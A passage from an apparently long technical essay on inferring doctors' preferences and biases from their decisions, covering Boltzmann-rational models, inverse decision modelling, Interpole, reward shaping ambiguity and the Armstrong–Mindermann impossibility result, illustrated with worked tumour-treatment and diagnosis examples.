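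Berg and Gigerenzer raise another objection that applies directly to a linear reward. In a weighted sum, enough of one outcome can always make up for a loss in another. In their example, a standard model with terms for ice cream and time with one's grandmother implies that some amount of ice cream would compensate for losing nearly all of that time. People often use strict requirements instead, such as refusing to consider any house below a certain size. Berg and Gigerenzer cite a review of studies that traced how people decide. It found clear evidence for such rules, but found evidence for weighing and adding only in tasks with few options and few attributes.

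A doctor may have strict requirements too, such as never giving a certain drug to patients with failing kidneys. A linear reward can imitate this because the benefit of shrinking the tumour has an upper limit. With weights of -1 on tumour volume and -10 on kidney failure, no reduction in tumour volume would justify the drug. The predictions are right, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the doctor thinks kidney failure is ten times as bad as the largest possible tumour. The doctor has never compared the two, and a weight of -50 on kidney failure would fit just as well.

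Berg and Gigerenzer also discuss a reply from the economist Lipman, who argues that the optimisation in a model can be the modeller's way of representing people, without implying that people solve the problem themselves. They answer that this is Friedman's doctrine again. That is true, but it refutes Lipman only if the doctrine is wrong for the purpose at hand. Friedman wrote that assumptions need only be good enough approximations for the purpose, so the question has to be argued separately for each use.

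### What an as-if reading can support

An as-if reading is enough for summarising observed choices. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients with the same drug, but one treats tumours from 0.4 upwards and the other from 0.6. Weights of (-0.5, -0.5) and (-0.4, -0.6) describe the difference correctly whether the doctors calculate, follow protocols or copy their colleagues. Stating the two thresholds would work equally well here, but weights become more useful when the treatments have many effects and no single threshold describes the decisions.

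Weights that fit past behaviour may not predict behaviour under changed conditions. Suppose a new version of the drug works just as well but adds only 0.1 of side effects. The weights (-0.5, -0.5) now recommend treating tumours from 0.2 upwards, because the gain of $0.25x$ only has to outweigh a penalty of 0.05. The doctor who follows the protocol still starts at 0.4, so the prediction is wrong for every patient with a tumour between 0.2 and 0.4. The old records could not have revealed this, because the weights and the protocol agreed on every patient in them.

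The prediction might come true later. If a committee wrote the protocol by weighing the two outcomes equally, it may lower the threshold to 0.2 at its next meeting. An auditor who wants to make predictions therefore needs to know what keeps the decisions in line with the outcomes, and how quickly it responds to a change. Finding this out takes a conversation with the hospital, possibly a short one.

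An as-if reading is also a poor basis for blame. If the fitted weights suggest that a doctor gives too little importance to side effects, the doctor may care little about them, but may also have believed the drug was milder than it is or followed a protocol the hospital requires. We would judge these cases differently, and in the last one the complaint should go to whoever wrote the protocol.

To correct a mistake, an auditor has to know what kind of mistake it is. In a simulation by Jarrett and colleagues, an agent diagnoses patients who are equally likely to be ill or healthy, using a test that is right 70% of the time. The agent loses 1 point for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. Two positive results leave about a 16% chance that the patient is healthy, and three leave about 7%. An unbiased agent waits for the third positive result before calling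 the patient ill.

The researchers simulated two agents that tended to stop after two tests. One treated the tests as more informative than they are. The other read the evidence correctly but needed too little of it before deciding. The researchers then applied standard Bayesian IRL, which assumed no bias. In the reward it recovered for the first agent, a wrong diagnosis was 2.70 times as bad as a correct one was good. For the second agent, the figure was 2.60. With an uncertainty of about 0.3 in each, the two estimates were practically the same, and both were well below the true figure of 3.6.

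An auditor who trusted those rewards would tell both agents that wrong diagnoses are worse than they think. But both were already pursuing the correct reward. The one that overreacts needs to learn how reliable the tests are, and the one that stops early needs to wait for more evidence. (The next section explains how Jarrett and colleagues distinguish them by fitting the biases themselves.)

It may be unclear whether a departure from the inferred reward is a mistake. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that economists often treat any departure from their model of rational choice as an error, without checking whether it does any harm. They knew of no study showing that people who depart from the model earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. A ruler can show that someone misjudged the length of a line, but an inferred reward can't show in the same way that a decision was wrong, because the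 auditor inferred it from the decisions under examination. The auditor should look at what happened to the patients before calling a departure a mistake.

### Exact and noisy choice on two patients

The choice between exact and Boltzmann-rational behaviour also affects how precise the weights look. Take patients A and B again, with only the next visit counting. Treating either one reduces tumour volume by 0.30, and it adds 0.30 of side effects for A and 0.10 for B. Suppose the doctor is aggressive, with weights of (-0.7, -0.3), and Boltzmann-rational with a sharpness $\beta$ of 10. The log-odds of treating are the sharpness times the advantage of treating:

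$$\text{A: } 10\,(0.7 \times 0.30 - 0.3 \times 0.30) = 1.2, \qquad \text{B: } 10\,(0.7 \times 0.30 - 0.3 \times 0.10) = 1.8.$$

These correspond to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.86. An auditor who knows only the two probabilities can work backwards, as in the maximum-entropy example. Subtracting the log-odds for A from those for B gives $0.20\,\beta|w_z| = 0.6$, so $\beta|w_z| = 3$ and $\beta|w_u| = 7$. The ratio of $|w_u|$ to $|w_z|$ is therefore 7:3. If the weights' absolute values sum to 1, the sharpness $\beta$ is 10 and the weights are (-0.7, -0.3).

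An exact maximiser with the same weights would treat every patient who resembles A or B. As in the first section, the auditor could then conclude only that tumour volume counts at least as much as side effects. The Boltzmann calculation is more precise because the doctor sometimes errs by leaving such patients untreated. At a sharpness of 100, the doctor would leave about six in a million patients like A untreated, and an ordinary record would again give the auditor only a lower limit.

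Exact maximisation also cannot fit the noisy doctor's record. The doctor treats some patients like A and not others, which is only optimal if the weights are equal. But with equal weights, every patient like B should be treated, so a single untreated one contradicts the model. Every decision fits only if both weights are zero. Under the Boltzmann model with a sharpness of 10, leaving B untreated has a probability of 14%, and one such decision shifts the estimate a little.

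CIRL still returns an answer for this record because it compares average results instead of checking each decision. But each policy it considers is exactly optimal for some set of weights. If half the patients are like A and half like B, the noisy doctor's average tumour volume and side effects are about (0.456, 0.359). Treating everyone gives (0.40, 0.40), which is closer than any other policy that treats all or none of each group. Every weight ratio above one makes that policy optimal, so CIRL would return whichever weights its search was using when it found the policy. A real hospital has many more kinds of patient, which narrows this range of ratios.

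The Boltzmann model produces an exact ratio, but small samples can make it unreliable. With 100 patients of each kind, we would expect the doctor to treat about 77 and 86, and chance typically moves each number by three or four. If the doctor treated 80 and 83, the same calculation would give a ratio of 5.6 instead of 2.3.

The calculation also depends on why the doctor's choices vary. Suppose the doctor is an exact maximiser who makes mistakes on 18.5% of patients, regardless of how much is at stake. We would expect this doctor to treat 81 or 82 of the 100 patients in each group. A gap as large as the one between 77 and 86 would occur about one time in ten, so the auditor couldn't confidently rule out this explanation, under which the ratio could be anything above one. With 1,000 patients in each group, a proportionally equal gap would rule it out.

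The record might instead combine several doctors who never make mistakes. If 77% of the decisions come from doctors with ratios above one, 9% from doctors with ratios between one third and one, and 14% from doctors with lower ratios, the overall frequencies are again 77% and 86%, even if no doctor has a ratio of 7:3. An auditor can test for this by checking whether the same doctor treats similar patients differently.

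Jarrett and colleagues use a more general version of the Boltzmann rule, in which the expert starts from a default, such as a clinical guideline, and departs from it when the stakes are high enough. This adds the default's log-odds to both equations. The two equations then have three unknowns, so quite different doctors fit the same record. In the table, patient C is a new kind of patient, for whom treatment reduces tumour volume by 0.10 and adds 0.10 of side effects.

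| Default chance of treating | Weights | Sharpness | A treated | B treated | C treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (-0.70, -0.30) | 10 | 77% | 86% | 60% |
| 65% | (-0.625, -0.375) | 8 | 77% | 86% | 69% |
| 77% | (-0.50, -0.50) | 6 | 77% | 86% | 77% |

The doctor in the last row weighs the two outcomes equally but is in the habit of treating. The ordinary Boltzmann model has no term for habit, so it would misclassify this doctor as aggressive. Patients like C would reveal the error, because treatment does so little for their tumours that the habit matters more, but more patients like A and B would not. An auditor who suspects a habit should therefore look at what the doctor does when the choice makes little difference.

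## Measuring how an expert departs from optimal

A hospital that already knows how it wants its doctors to weigh outcomes can fix the reward and ask how far their decisions fall short of optimal under it. Jarrett and colleagues developed *inverse decision modelling* for questions of this kind, and IRL is a special case of it.

### Fixing a standard and inferring the rest

The analyst starts with a model that predicts behaviour from quantities such as the reward, the discount factor, the expert's beliefs about the disease and how consistently the expert chooses. The analyst fixes some of these as a standard, then searches for the values of the others that best reproduce the recorded actions.

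Even the best-fitting model may fit poorly, so Jarrett and colleagues recommend checking that it predicts actions about as well as an unrestricted model.

Their worked example is *inverse bounded rational control*. It describes an expert who has imperfect knowledge and a limited capacity to process information, and who maximises

$$\text{expected reward} - \alpha\,D_{\text{action}} - \beta\,D_{\text{world}} - \eta\,D_{\text{belief}}.$$

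Each $D$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $D_{\text{action}}$ is the distance between the expert's choices and a default, such as a clinical guideline. $D_{\text{world}}$ is the distance between the expert's assumptions about the world and a neutral view based on the evidence. $D_{\text{belief}}$ is the distance between the expert's updated beliefs and a baseline, so it grows when new results are surprising.

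The first parameter controls the *flexibility* of decisions. If $b$ is the expert's belief about the patient (a probability for each possible condition) and $\tilde\pi(a)$ is the default probability of action $a$, the decision policy is

$$\pi(a\mid b) = \frac{\tilde\pi(a)\,e^{Q(b,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi(a')\,e^{Q(b,a')/\alpha}}.$$

Suppose one action is worth 1 point more than another, and the default gives them equal probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the expert picks the better action with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. With $\alpha = 10$, the probability is 0.52. If the default favours the worse action four to one, these probabilities fall to 0.65 and 0.22. The sharpness of the Boltzmann rule, which earlier sections called $\beta$, is $1/\alpha$ here, and $\beta$ has a different meaning in this model.

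Here $\beta$ controls *optimism*. The expert considers several possible models of the world and weights each in proportion to its neutral plausibility times $e^{K/\beta}$, where $K$ is the expected value if that model is true. Suppose a test could be 70% or 80% accurate, both equally plausible, and the higher accuracy would be worth 2 points more to the doctor. With $\beta = 1.25$, the doctor puts 83% of the weight on the higher accuracy. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the split is almost exactly even. A large $\beta$ therefore means the doctor is nearly neutral, and a negative $\beta$ means the doctor is pessimistic.

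The third parameter, $\eta$, controls the *adaptivity* of beliefs. When it is large and positive, the model penalizes the expert for surprising results. Another test might produce one, so the expert has a reason to stop testing and settle on a diagnosis.

### Two doctors who diagnose too early

Jarrett and colleagues tested this model on the diagnosis task from the previous section, which deducts 1 point for a test, awards 10 for a correct diagnosis and deducts 36 for a wrong one.

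An unbiased maximiser is 84% sure of illness after two positive results and 93% sure after three. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.95, testing again after two positives is only slightly better than diagnosing, at about 3.2 points versus about 2.9.

A doctor who overreacts to results, believing that a 70% accurate test is 80% accurate, reaches a probability of 0.94 after two positives and stops testing. A doctor who correctly calculates 0.84 but has a low threshold also stops after two positives.

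Ordinary Bayesian IRL gave the two simulated agents almost the same reward because it could explain their early stopping only by lowering the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. For an agent that maximises expected reward and knows the test's accuracy, stopping after two positive results is best when that penalty is between about 1.1 and 3.2 times the reward for a correct diagnosis.

Jarrett and colleagues then held the reward at its true value and inferred $\beta$ and $\eta$ together from 1,000 simulated trajectories, which distinguished the two agents. The overreacting agent had a $\beta$ of 1.25 and an $\eta$ close to zero, while the agent that stopped too readily had a $\beta$ of 1,000 and an $\eta$ of 75.

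This test was easy in one respect, because the formulas used to interpret the agents had also generated their behaviour. Real doctors may overreact in ways the formulas don't describe. In the simplest version of the example, where one doctor has a fixed false belief and the other has a low threshold, no method could tell them apart using only patients who start at even odds. Patients with different initial risks would help. Suppose the overreacting doctor requires 90% confidence before diagnosing an illness, and the other doctor, who judges the diagnostic test correctly, requires 80%. The table shows how many positive results in a row each doctor needs, with their resulting confidence in brackets.

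| Chance of illness before testing | Doctor who overreacts | Doctor with a low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 (0.94) | 4 (0.88) |
| 50% | 2 (0.94) | 2 (0.84) |
| 80% | 1 (0.94) | 0 (0.80) |

The low-threshold doctor diagnoses a high-risk patient without any test, while the overreacting doctor still wants one. For low-risk patients, the reverse is true. An auditor who suspects either bias should look at both high-risk and low-risk patients, since the doctor's decisions may not reveal it in typical cases.

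### The Alzheimer's records

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the model to records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research study with visits every six months. At each visit, the doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan. The standard subtracted 1 point for a scan and added 2.5 points once the doctor was more than 90% certain whether the patient had normal function, mild impairment or dementia.

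They report one value of $\beta$ for all patients and one for each of three higher-risk groups, including carriers of ApoE4, a genetic risk factor for the disease. To show what these values mean, the last column of the table gives the extra weight the doctor puts on the more promising of two equally plausible models of the world when their predictions differ by 1 point.

| Patients | $\beta$ | Extra weight on the more promising model |
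|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
| Carriers of ApoE4 | 601.74 | 0.17% |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.11% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

The researchers conclude that doctors are significantly less optimistic about the three groups, and "even more so" about patients over 75. But the values for all three groups are so close to neutral that the differences between them hardly matter. Only the gap between these groups and the overall figure could visibly affect decisions.

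Even that gap is hard to assess, because neither the main text nor the appendices give an interval or a significance test for any of the four values. The researchers do give a margin of error for the cost ratios in their simulation. They estimated the parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo, with random steps of about 0.1 in the logarithm of $\beta$. If large values of $\beta$ fit the records about equally well, the chain could drift from 600 to 2,265 in about 200 of its 10,000 steps. The ranking of the three groups might then be due to chance in the sampling.

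The overall $\beta$ of 3.86 is also puzzling if doctors are neutral about women, older patients and carriers. Either doctors are much more optimistic about the remaining patients, or the estimates are unstable. Separate figures for men, younger patients and non-carriers would help to settle this, but Jarrett and colleagues don't give them.

The appendices do describe the data and the model's accuracy. The researchers had 1,626 patients, with a median of three consecutive visits, after removing cases without a dementia rating and cutting each record at the first missed visit. Their model's probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of five other methods (an error of 0.16, against 0.17 to 0.24). Its precision-recall score, another measure of how well it predicted scans, was 0.77, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for the others. They found no statistically significant difference.

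The model predicts scans adequately, but that doesn't show that optimism is the right explanation. The standard assigns the same 2.5 points to certainty about every patient. If doctors think certainty is worth more for a carrier of ApoE4, the model can only represent that through the doctor's biases. The data also come from a research study, so some scans may have followed the study's schedule instead of a doctor's judgement.

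### Beliefs and boundaries without a reward

An auditor who distrusts any fixed reward can analyze the expert's behavior without one. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) describes a method for this called Interpole. It infers how the expert updates beliefs and which beliefs lead to which actions, without assuming that either is correct by outside standards.

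Each action $a$ has a typical belief $\mu_a$, and the expert is most likely to take the action whose typical belief is closest to the current one:

$$\pi(a\mid b) \propto e^{-k\lVert b-\mu_a\rVert^2}.$$

The number $k$ sets how sharply the choice changes. Suppose only two conditions are possible, dementia and normal function. If the typical belief for ordering a scan is a 50% chance of dementia and the typical belief for not ordering one is 10%, the boundary is at 30%. With three conditions, an auditor can draw the beliefs as points in a triangle and the boundaries as lines across it, then trace how the belief about a patient changes from visit to visit.

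Hüyük and colleagues tested whether Interpole could detect a mistaken belief. They simulated a doctor who thought that a test missed fewer ill patients than it did. Starting from even odds, this doctor tended to declare a patient healthy after two negative results. Interpole correctly inferred that the doctor waited for about 90% confidence. A rival method, which first estimated the test's real accuracy and assumed the doctor knew it, reproduced the same behaviour but put the threshold at about 70%. An auditor using the rival method would advise the doctor to wait for more confidence, although the doctor is already careful and instead needs to learn how often the test misses an illness.

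In their simulations with an unbiased doctor, predictive accuracy was a poor guide to such errors. Interpole and the best competing IRL method predicted when the doctor would stop testing almost equally well, with errors of 5.38 and 5.42. But the IRL method's error in reconstructing the doctor's beliefs was more than 40 times Interpole's. In a real hospital, the auditor can measure only the prediction error, because nobody has a record of the doctor's true beliefs.

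Hüyük and colleagues used the inferred beliefs to look for questionable decisions in the same Alzheimer's records. They found that 6.5% of patients were apparently diagnosed late, after a delayed scan that immediately led to near-certainty that the patient was deteriorating. They also estimated that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, since no result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much. These findings could help an auditor choose which files to read, but they are weaker evidence of bad care, because the method compares each decision with the doctors' own typical policy and a scan a year earlier might not have shown the deterioration yet.

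Nine clinicians from four countries also compared ways of presenting the decisions. All nine preferred a patient's inferred beliefs to the raw sequence of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function. This is some evidence against using rewards to explain individual decisions, but the sample is small, and the survey measured preference, which may differ from what would help clinicians predict a colleague's decisions.

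Leaving out the reward is a disadvantage when circumstances change. If scans become cheaper, an auditor with a reward function can lower the cost of a scan in that function and calculate which decisions should change. Interpole shows where the boundary was under the old price but not why it was there, so an auditor can't use it to predict where the boundary will move.

### Experts who look only so far ahead

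An expert with accurate beliefs and sensible goals can still fail to think far enough ahead. An auditor might misread this in the case of Patient A from the first section. At the next visit, treatment reduces tumour volume by as much as it increases side effects. Over the next two visits, with a discount factor of 0.9, it reduces total tumour volume by 1.02 and adds 0.39 of side effects.

Suppose a doctor gives tumour volume 0.9 times the weight of side effects, but considers only the next visit. This doctor leaves A untreated. An auditor who assumes that the doctor considered both visits would conclude that the ratio of the two weights is below $0.39/1.02 = 0.38$. The auditor would therefore think that a doctor with nearly balanced priorities cares far more about side effects than about the tumour.

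Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) argue in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that adding Boltzmann noise doesn't account for how hard an action's value is to work out, because the Boltzmann rule bases the action's probability on its true value. Their example is an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is difficult to find. The best route is the same length whether it is easy or difficult to find, so a Boltzmann model must predict the same behaviour in both cases.

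Their alternative gives each expert a budget, the number of steps the expert can spend on working out what to do. The analyst infers the budgets along with the reward. For a budget of $n$ steps, the model stops the expert's search after $n$ steps and uses the best answer so far. The probability of an action is the average over possible budgets:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_n p(n)\,\pi_n(a\mid s).$$

Running searches of several different lengths is computationally feasible when each step builds on the one before, because the longest search also produces the answers for all the shorter ones.

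Jacob and colleagues first simulated five maze agents that could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. Their method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. As in the diagnosis example, the model used for the inference had also generated the data.

The gains were much smaller with people. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. When players were grouped by skill, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann model. When games were grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model (82.7% against 83.5%). In chess, it correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with about 43.8% for a model that varied how players explored possible moves and 42.1%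 for direct imitation.

The inferred chess budgets are more persuasive than these small gains. The budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. The fitting did not require them to increase with the time available, so the increase is an independent sign that they measure something like planning. Chess also has an advantage over medicine, because the researchers could safely assume that players wanted to win.

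More recent methods differ in how many limitations they allow an agent to have. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goals and beliefs together, so it can recognise when an agent is acting sensibly on false information. But it represents every other departure from optimal with a single noise parameter, and the objection about the two stars also applies.

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) infers how many steps ahead an agent plans and how many observations it can remember. The simulated agents lose 1 point for each hidden reward they uncover in a branching tree, then choose a path. An agent with a memory of two remembers only the last two rewards it saw. The researchers ask which trees would reveal most about these limits on planning and memory,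 and find that no single tree is best for every purpose.

An auditor can't design patients in this way, but can choose which records to examine. To measure how far ahead a doctor plans, the auditor would need patients like A, for whom the best decision changes when the later visit counts, rather than patients whose treatment helps immediately. The tree task also records which information the agent looked at before choosing. A hospital's log of the test results a doctor opened would be a rough equivalent, and could show whether the doctor had considered a particular result.

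### When the standard is wrong

Inverse bounded rational control has eight components. In the Alzheimer's study, the researchers inferred three and fixed five: the reward, the discount factor, the default actions, the neutral view of the disease and the baseline for beliefs. The inferred numbers describe the doctors only relative to these fixed components.

The sizes of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ depend on the units of the reward. If an auditor doubles every reward in the diagnosis task, all three must double to produce the same behaviour. Two hospitals can therefore compare their doctors' values of $\beta$ only if they use the same standard on the same scale.

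A mistaken standard can also make a sound doctor look biased. Suppose better treatment means that a wrong diagnosis now does less harm, so the right penalty is 27 points and no longer 36. An unbiased doctor who knows this will stop after two positive tests, since the ratio of 2.7 falls within the range where doing so is best. An auditor who still uses 36 will see a doctor who diagnoses too early, and the model will attribute this to optimism, low adaptivity or some mixture of the two. The fit may be excellent, and more records of the same kind won't reveal the error. (Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, covered in the next section, shows how general this problem is.)

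Such mistakes are harder to notice in a richer model because it has more ways to fit the data despite them. If the doctor has an unusual belief, a model with only a reward might fit the doctor's decisions noticeably badly, but a model with three biases can usually fit them with some combination of the three. An auditor can guard against this by repeating the analysis with different standards. In the diagnosis task, that could mean setting the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 27, 36 and 45 points, and reporting only the biases that appear at all three.

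## What behaviour cannot reveal, and what wrong assumptions cost

Repeating an analysis under several standards can expose some mistakes. But different rewards sometimes predict exactly the same decisions, and no amount of data can distinguish them. This problem arises even when the analyst knows how the expert decides, and it is much worse when the analyst must also infer how the expert decides.

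### Rewards that lead to the same decisions

If we assume the expert maximises reward exactly, a reward of zero everywhere fits any record of behaviour. Assuming noisy choices removes this problem, because a Boltzmann-rational doctor with a reward of zero would choose between two actions with equal probability. A doctor who treats 77% of the patients who resemble A must therefore have some preference. Rescaling is harder to rule out, because doubling every reward and halving the sharpness leaves even a Boltzmann-rational doctor's choices the same. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only compares the weights with each other.

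*Potential shaping* causes more trouble. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then add to the reward the discounted potential of the next situation $s'$, minus the potential of the current one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of decisions, the added terms cancel. The first visit adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which removes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ again. If the potentials are bounded, only the first one survives:

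$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the doctor has no reason to act differently.

Suppose a doctor cares about how much the tumour has shrunk since the last visit, and gets a reward of 1 for each unit of shrinkage. If the volume goes from $x$ to $x'$, the reward is $x - x'$. Shaping it with the potential $\Phi(s) = x$ gives

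$$(x - x') + \gamma x' - x = -(1-\gamma)\,x'.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a doctor who puts a weight of 1 on tumour shrinkage acts exactly like one who puts a weight of -0.1 on the next tumour volume. The first doctor counts a unit of shrinkage once, while the second counts a lasting reduction in volume at every later visit, and $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 1$. If both doctors also put -0.1 on side effects, an analyst who fits weights on next outcomes will report (-0.5, -0.5) for both, even though the first doctor gives a unit of shrinkage ten times the weight of a unit of side effects.

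In the maximum-entropy model, this is essentially the only ambiguity, provided that the analyst knows the discount factor and how situations develop. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002, and to later work on IRL. Many rewards still fit the same policy, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them. For any values assigned to the situations, exactly one reward produces those values and makes the policy optimal. With 100 situations and two actions, the reward has 200 entries but the record supplies only 100 treatment probabilities, so 100 numbers remain free.

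Rawat and Rust describe the various IRL algorithms as different principles for picking one reward from a set that fits the observed behaviour equally well. Two algorithms can therefore produce different rewards for the same doctor, even though neither reward fits the record better.

The reward is even more ambiguous if the expert maximises it exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an exactly optimal policy generally doesn't reveal how the reward ranks the policies the expert rejected. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models recover that ranking when they are correct, because the expert's mistakes show which bad options are worse than others.

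### How a readable form removes the ambiguity

Restricting the reward to weights on next outcomes rules out this kind of reshaping. Let $x$ be the list of current measurements, $x'$ the list at the next visit, and $c \cdot x$ a potential that is linear in the measurements. Shaping turns the what-if reward into

$$(w + \gamma c)\cdot \mathbb{E}[x' \mid h,a] \;-\; c\cdot x.$$

The first part still has the permitted form, but the second, $c \cdot x$, puts weights on current measurements, which the form doesn't allow. Because $c \cdot x$ is the same for every action, other weights on the next outcomes could reproduce it only if they added the same amount whatever the doctor did. This is impossible in the tumour example. Treatment changes tumour volume and side effects in the ratio 1:1 for patient A and 3:1 for patient B, and only weights of zero give a combination that stays fixed for both. So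 $c$ has to be zero.

More complicated potentials could leave the weights ambiguous only if the difference between two sets of weights defined a reward under which every policy scored the same. This happens with the two blood-pressure readings that always move together, since moving weight from one to the other changes nothing.

The analyst has obtained a unique answer by stipulation, though, without finding evidence against the alternatives. The record is still consistent with a doctor who cares about shrinkage, and the analyst has only chosen to describe that doctor in terms of volume.

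### Evidence from a second environment

The two descriptions are no longer interchangeable if the discount factor changes. Suppose the hospital moves from monthly to quarterly visits, and both doctors keep scoring each visit as before. A discount factor of 0.9 a month becomes $0.9^3 = 0.73$ a quarter. The doctor who cares about volume still has weights of (-0.1, -0.1). The doctor who cares about shrinkage now acts as if tumour volume had a weight of $-(1-0.73) = -0.27$. For this doctor, an analyst would report (-0.73, -0.27) instead of (-0.5, -0.5).

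Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if a maximum-entropy expert pursues the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the current situation and the action, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

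That assumption makes a second environment informative. When the reward cannot depend on the next situation, the analyst has to write the shaping term as an average over possible next situations, and a new drug changes that average. A reward that matched the doctor's decisions under the old drug may then fail to match them under the new one. If the reward could also depend on the next situation, the potentials would cancel however patients respond to treatment, so a new drug would never help the analyst tell the shrinkage doctor from the volume doctor.

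The environments must also differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of reward shaping. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same false reward, that reward fits the expert's recorded behaviour in both environments and the ambiguity remains.

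Using several experts works the same way, as long as they share a reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that observing a single expert leaves one number in the reward undetermined for every situation, and studies how much experts in other environments help. Two hospitals with different drugs could provide this evidence, but only if their doctors want the same things, which may be what the auditor is trying to find out.

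An analyst who only wants to predict decisions under a new drug may not need the whole reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee correct transfer even when the reward remains partly ambiguous. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates the task, with guarantees on how many demonstrations it needs. This suits a robotics laboratory. A hospital can't change how tumours grow, but an auditor could ask doctors to make decisions about simulated patients chosen for this purpose.

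### When the analyst doesn't know how the expert decides

All of these results assume the analyst knows the expert's behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the analyst must infer both the reward and the *planner*, their term for how the expert turns the reward into actions. They assume the analyst knows the expert's policy perfectly, so more data would add nothing.

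Suppose a doctor treats patient B and leaves A alone. These explanations all fit:

- The doctor maximises a reward that gives 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The doctor minimises the negative of that reward.
- The doctor has a reward of zero and follows a fixed rule that ignores it.

If we assume nothing about the planner, any reward is consistent with any policy, because the planner could produce that policy whatever the reward. Observing the expert in more environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, though it does help with the ambiguity from potential shaping. Someone who always picks the worst action under $-R$ behaves the same in every environment as someone who always picks the best action under $R$.

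We can't identify the expert's reward just by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three explanations above, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether the doctor wants smaller tumours or larger ones.

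Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it occurs. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and participants in experiments have disagreed about which choice was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they have not proved this part. The formal result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

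Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of tumour volume and side effects rules out the first two explanations, since neither "1 point for whatever the policy does" nor its negative has that form. It still allows a reward of zero and doesn't settle the signs of the weights. A doctor who minimises a reward with weights of (+0.3, +0.7) is as easy to describe as one who maximises a reward with weights of (-0.3, -0.7). We reject the first description because we assume that doctors are reasonably good at getting what they want. This assumption is sensible for doctors, but an auditor should state it, since some experts do want bad outcomes. Abbeel and Ng's driver who tried to hit other cars would look, if we assumed that experts minimise their reward, like a careful driver who always chose the worst possible move.

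### Can an analyst learn the biases from data?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for the smallest set of these *normative assumptions* that would let an analyst infer the rest. Inverse bounded rational control relies on a strong one, because it fixes the whole reward to infer the biases.

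Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in 2019. Skalse and Abate say this approach learns the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, which avoids the setting of the impossibility result, but that it ran into significant practical challenges. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) write in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah and colleagues used demonstrations from several similar tasks and concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them.

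*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses ordinary supervised learning, training a model on examples to predict the reward directly from behaviour, however poor that behaviour is. This doesn't refute the impossibility result, because the rewards in the training examples must already be known. A hospital might obtain such examples by asking doctors to treat simulated patients according to stated priorities. The analyst would then have to assume that doctors make the same mistakes when pursuing their own priorities as when pursuing assigned ones. That assumption is also normative, but it is much easier to examine than the assumption that doctors are Boltzmann-rational.

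### A doctor with a false belief

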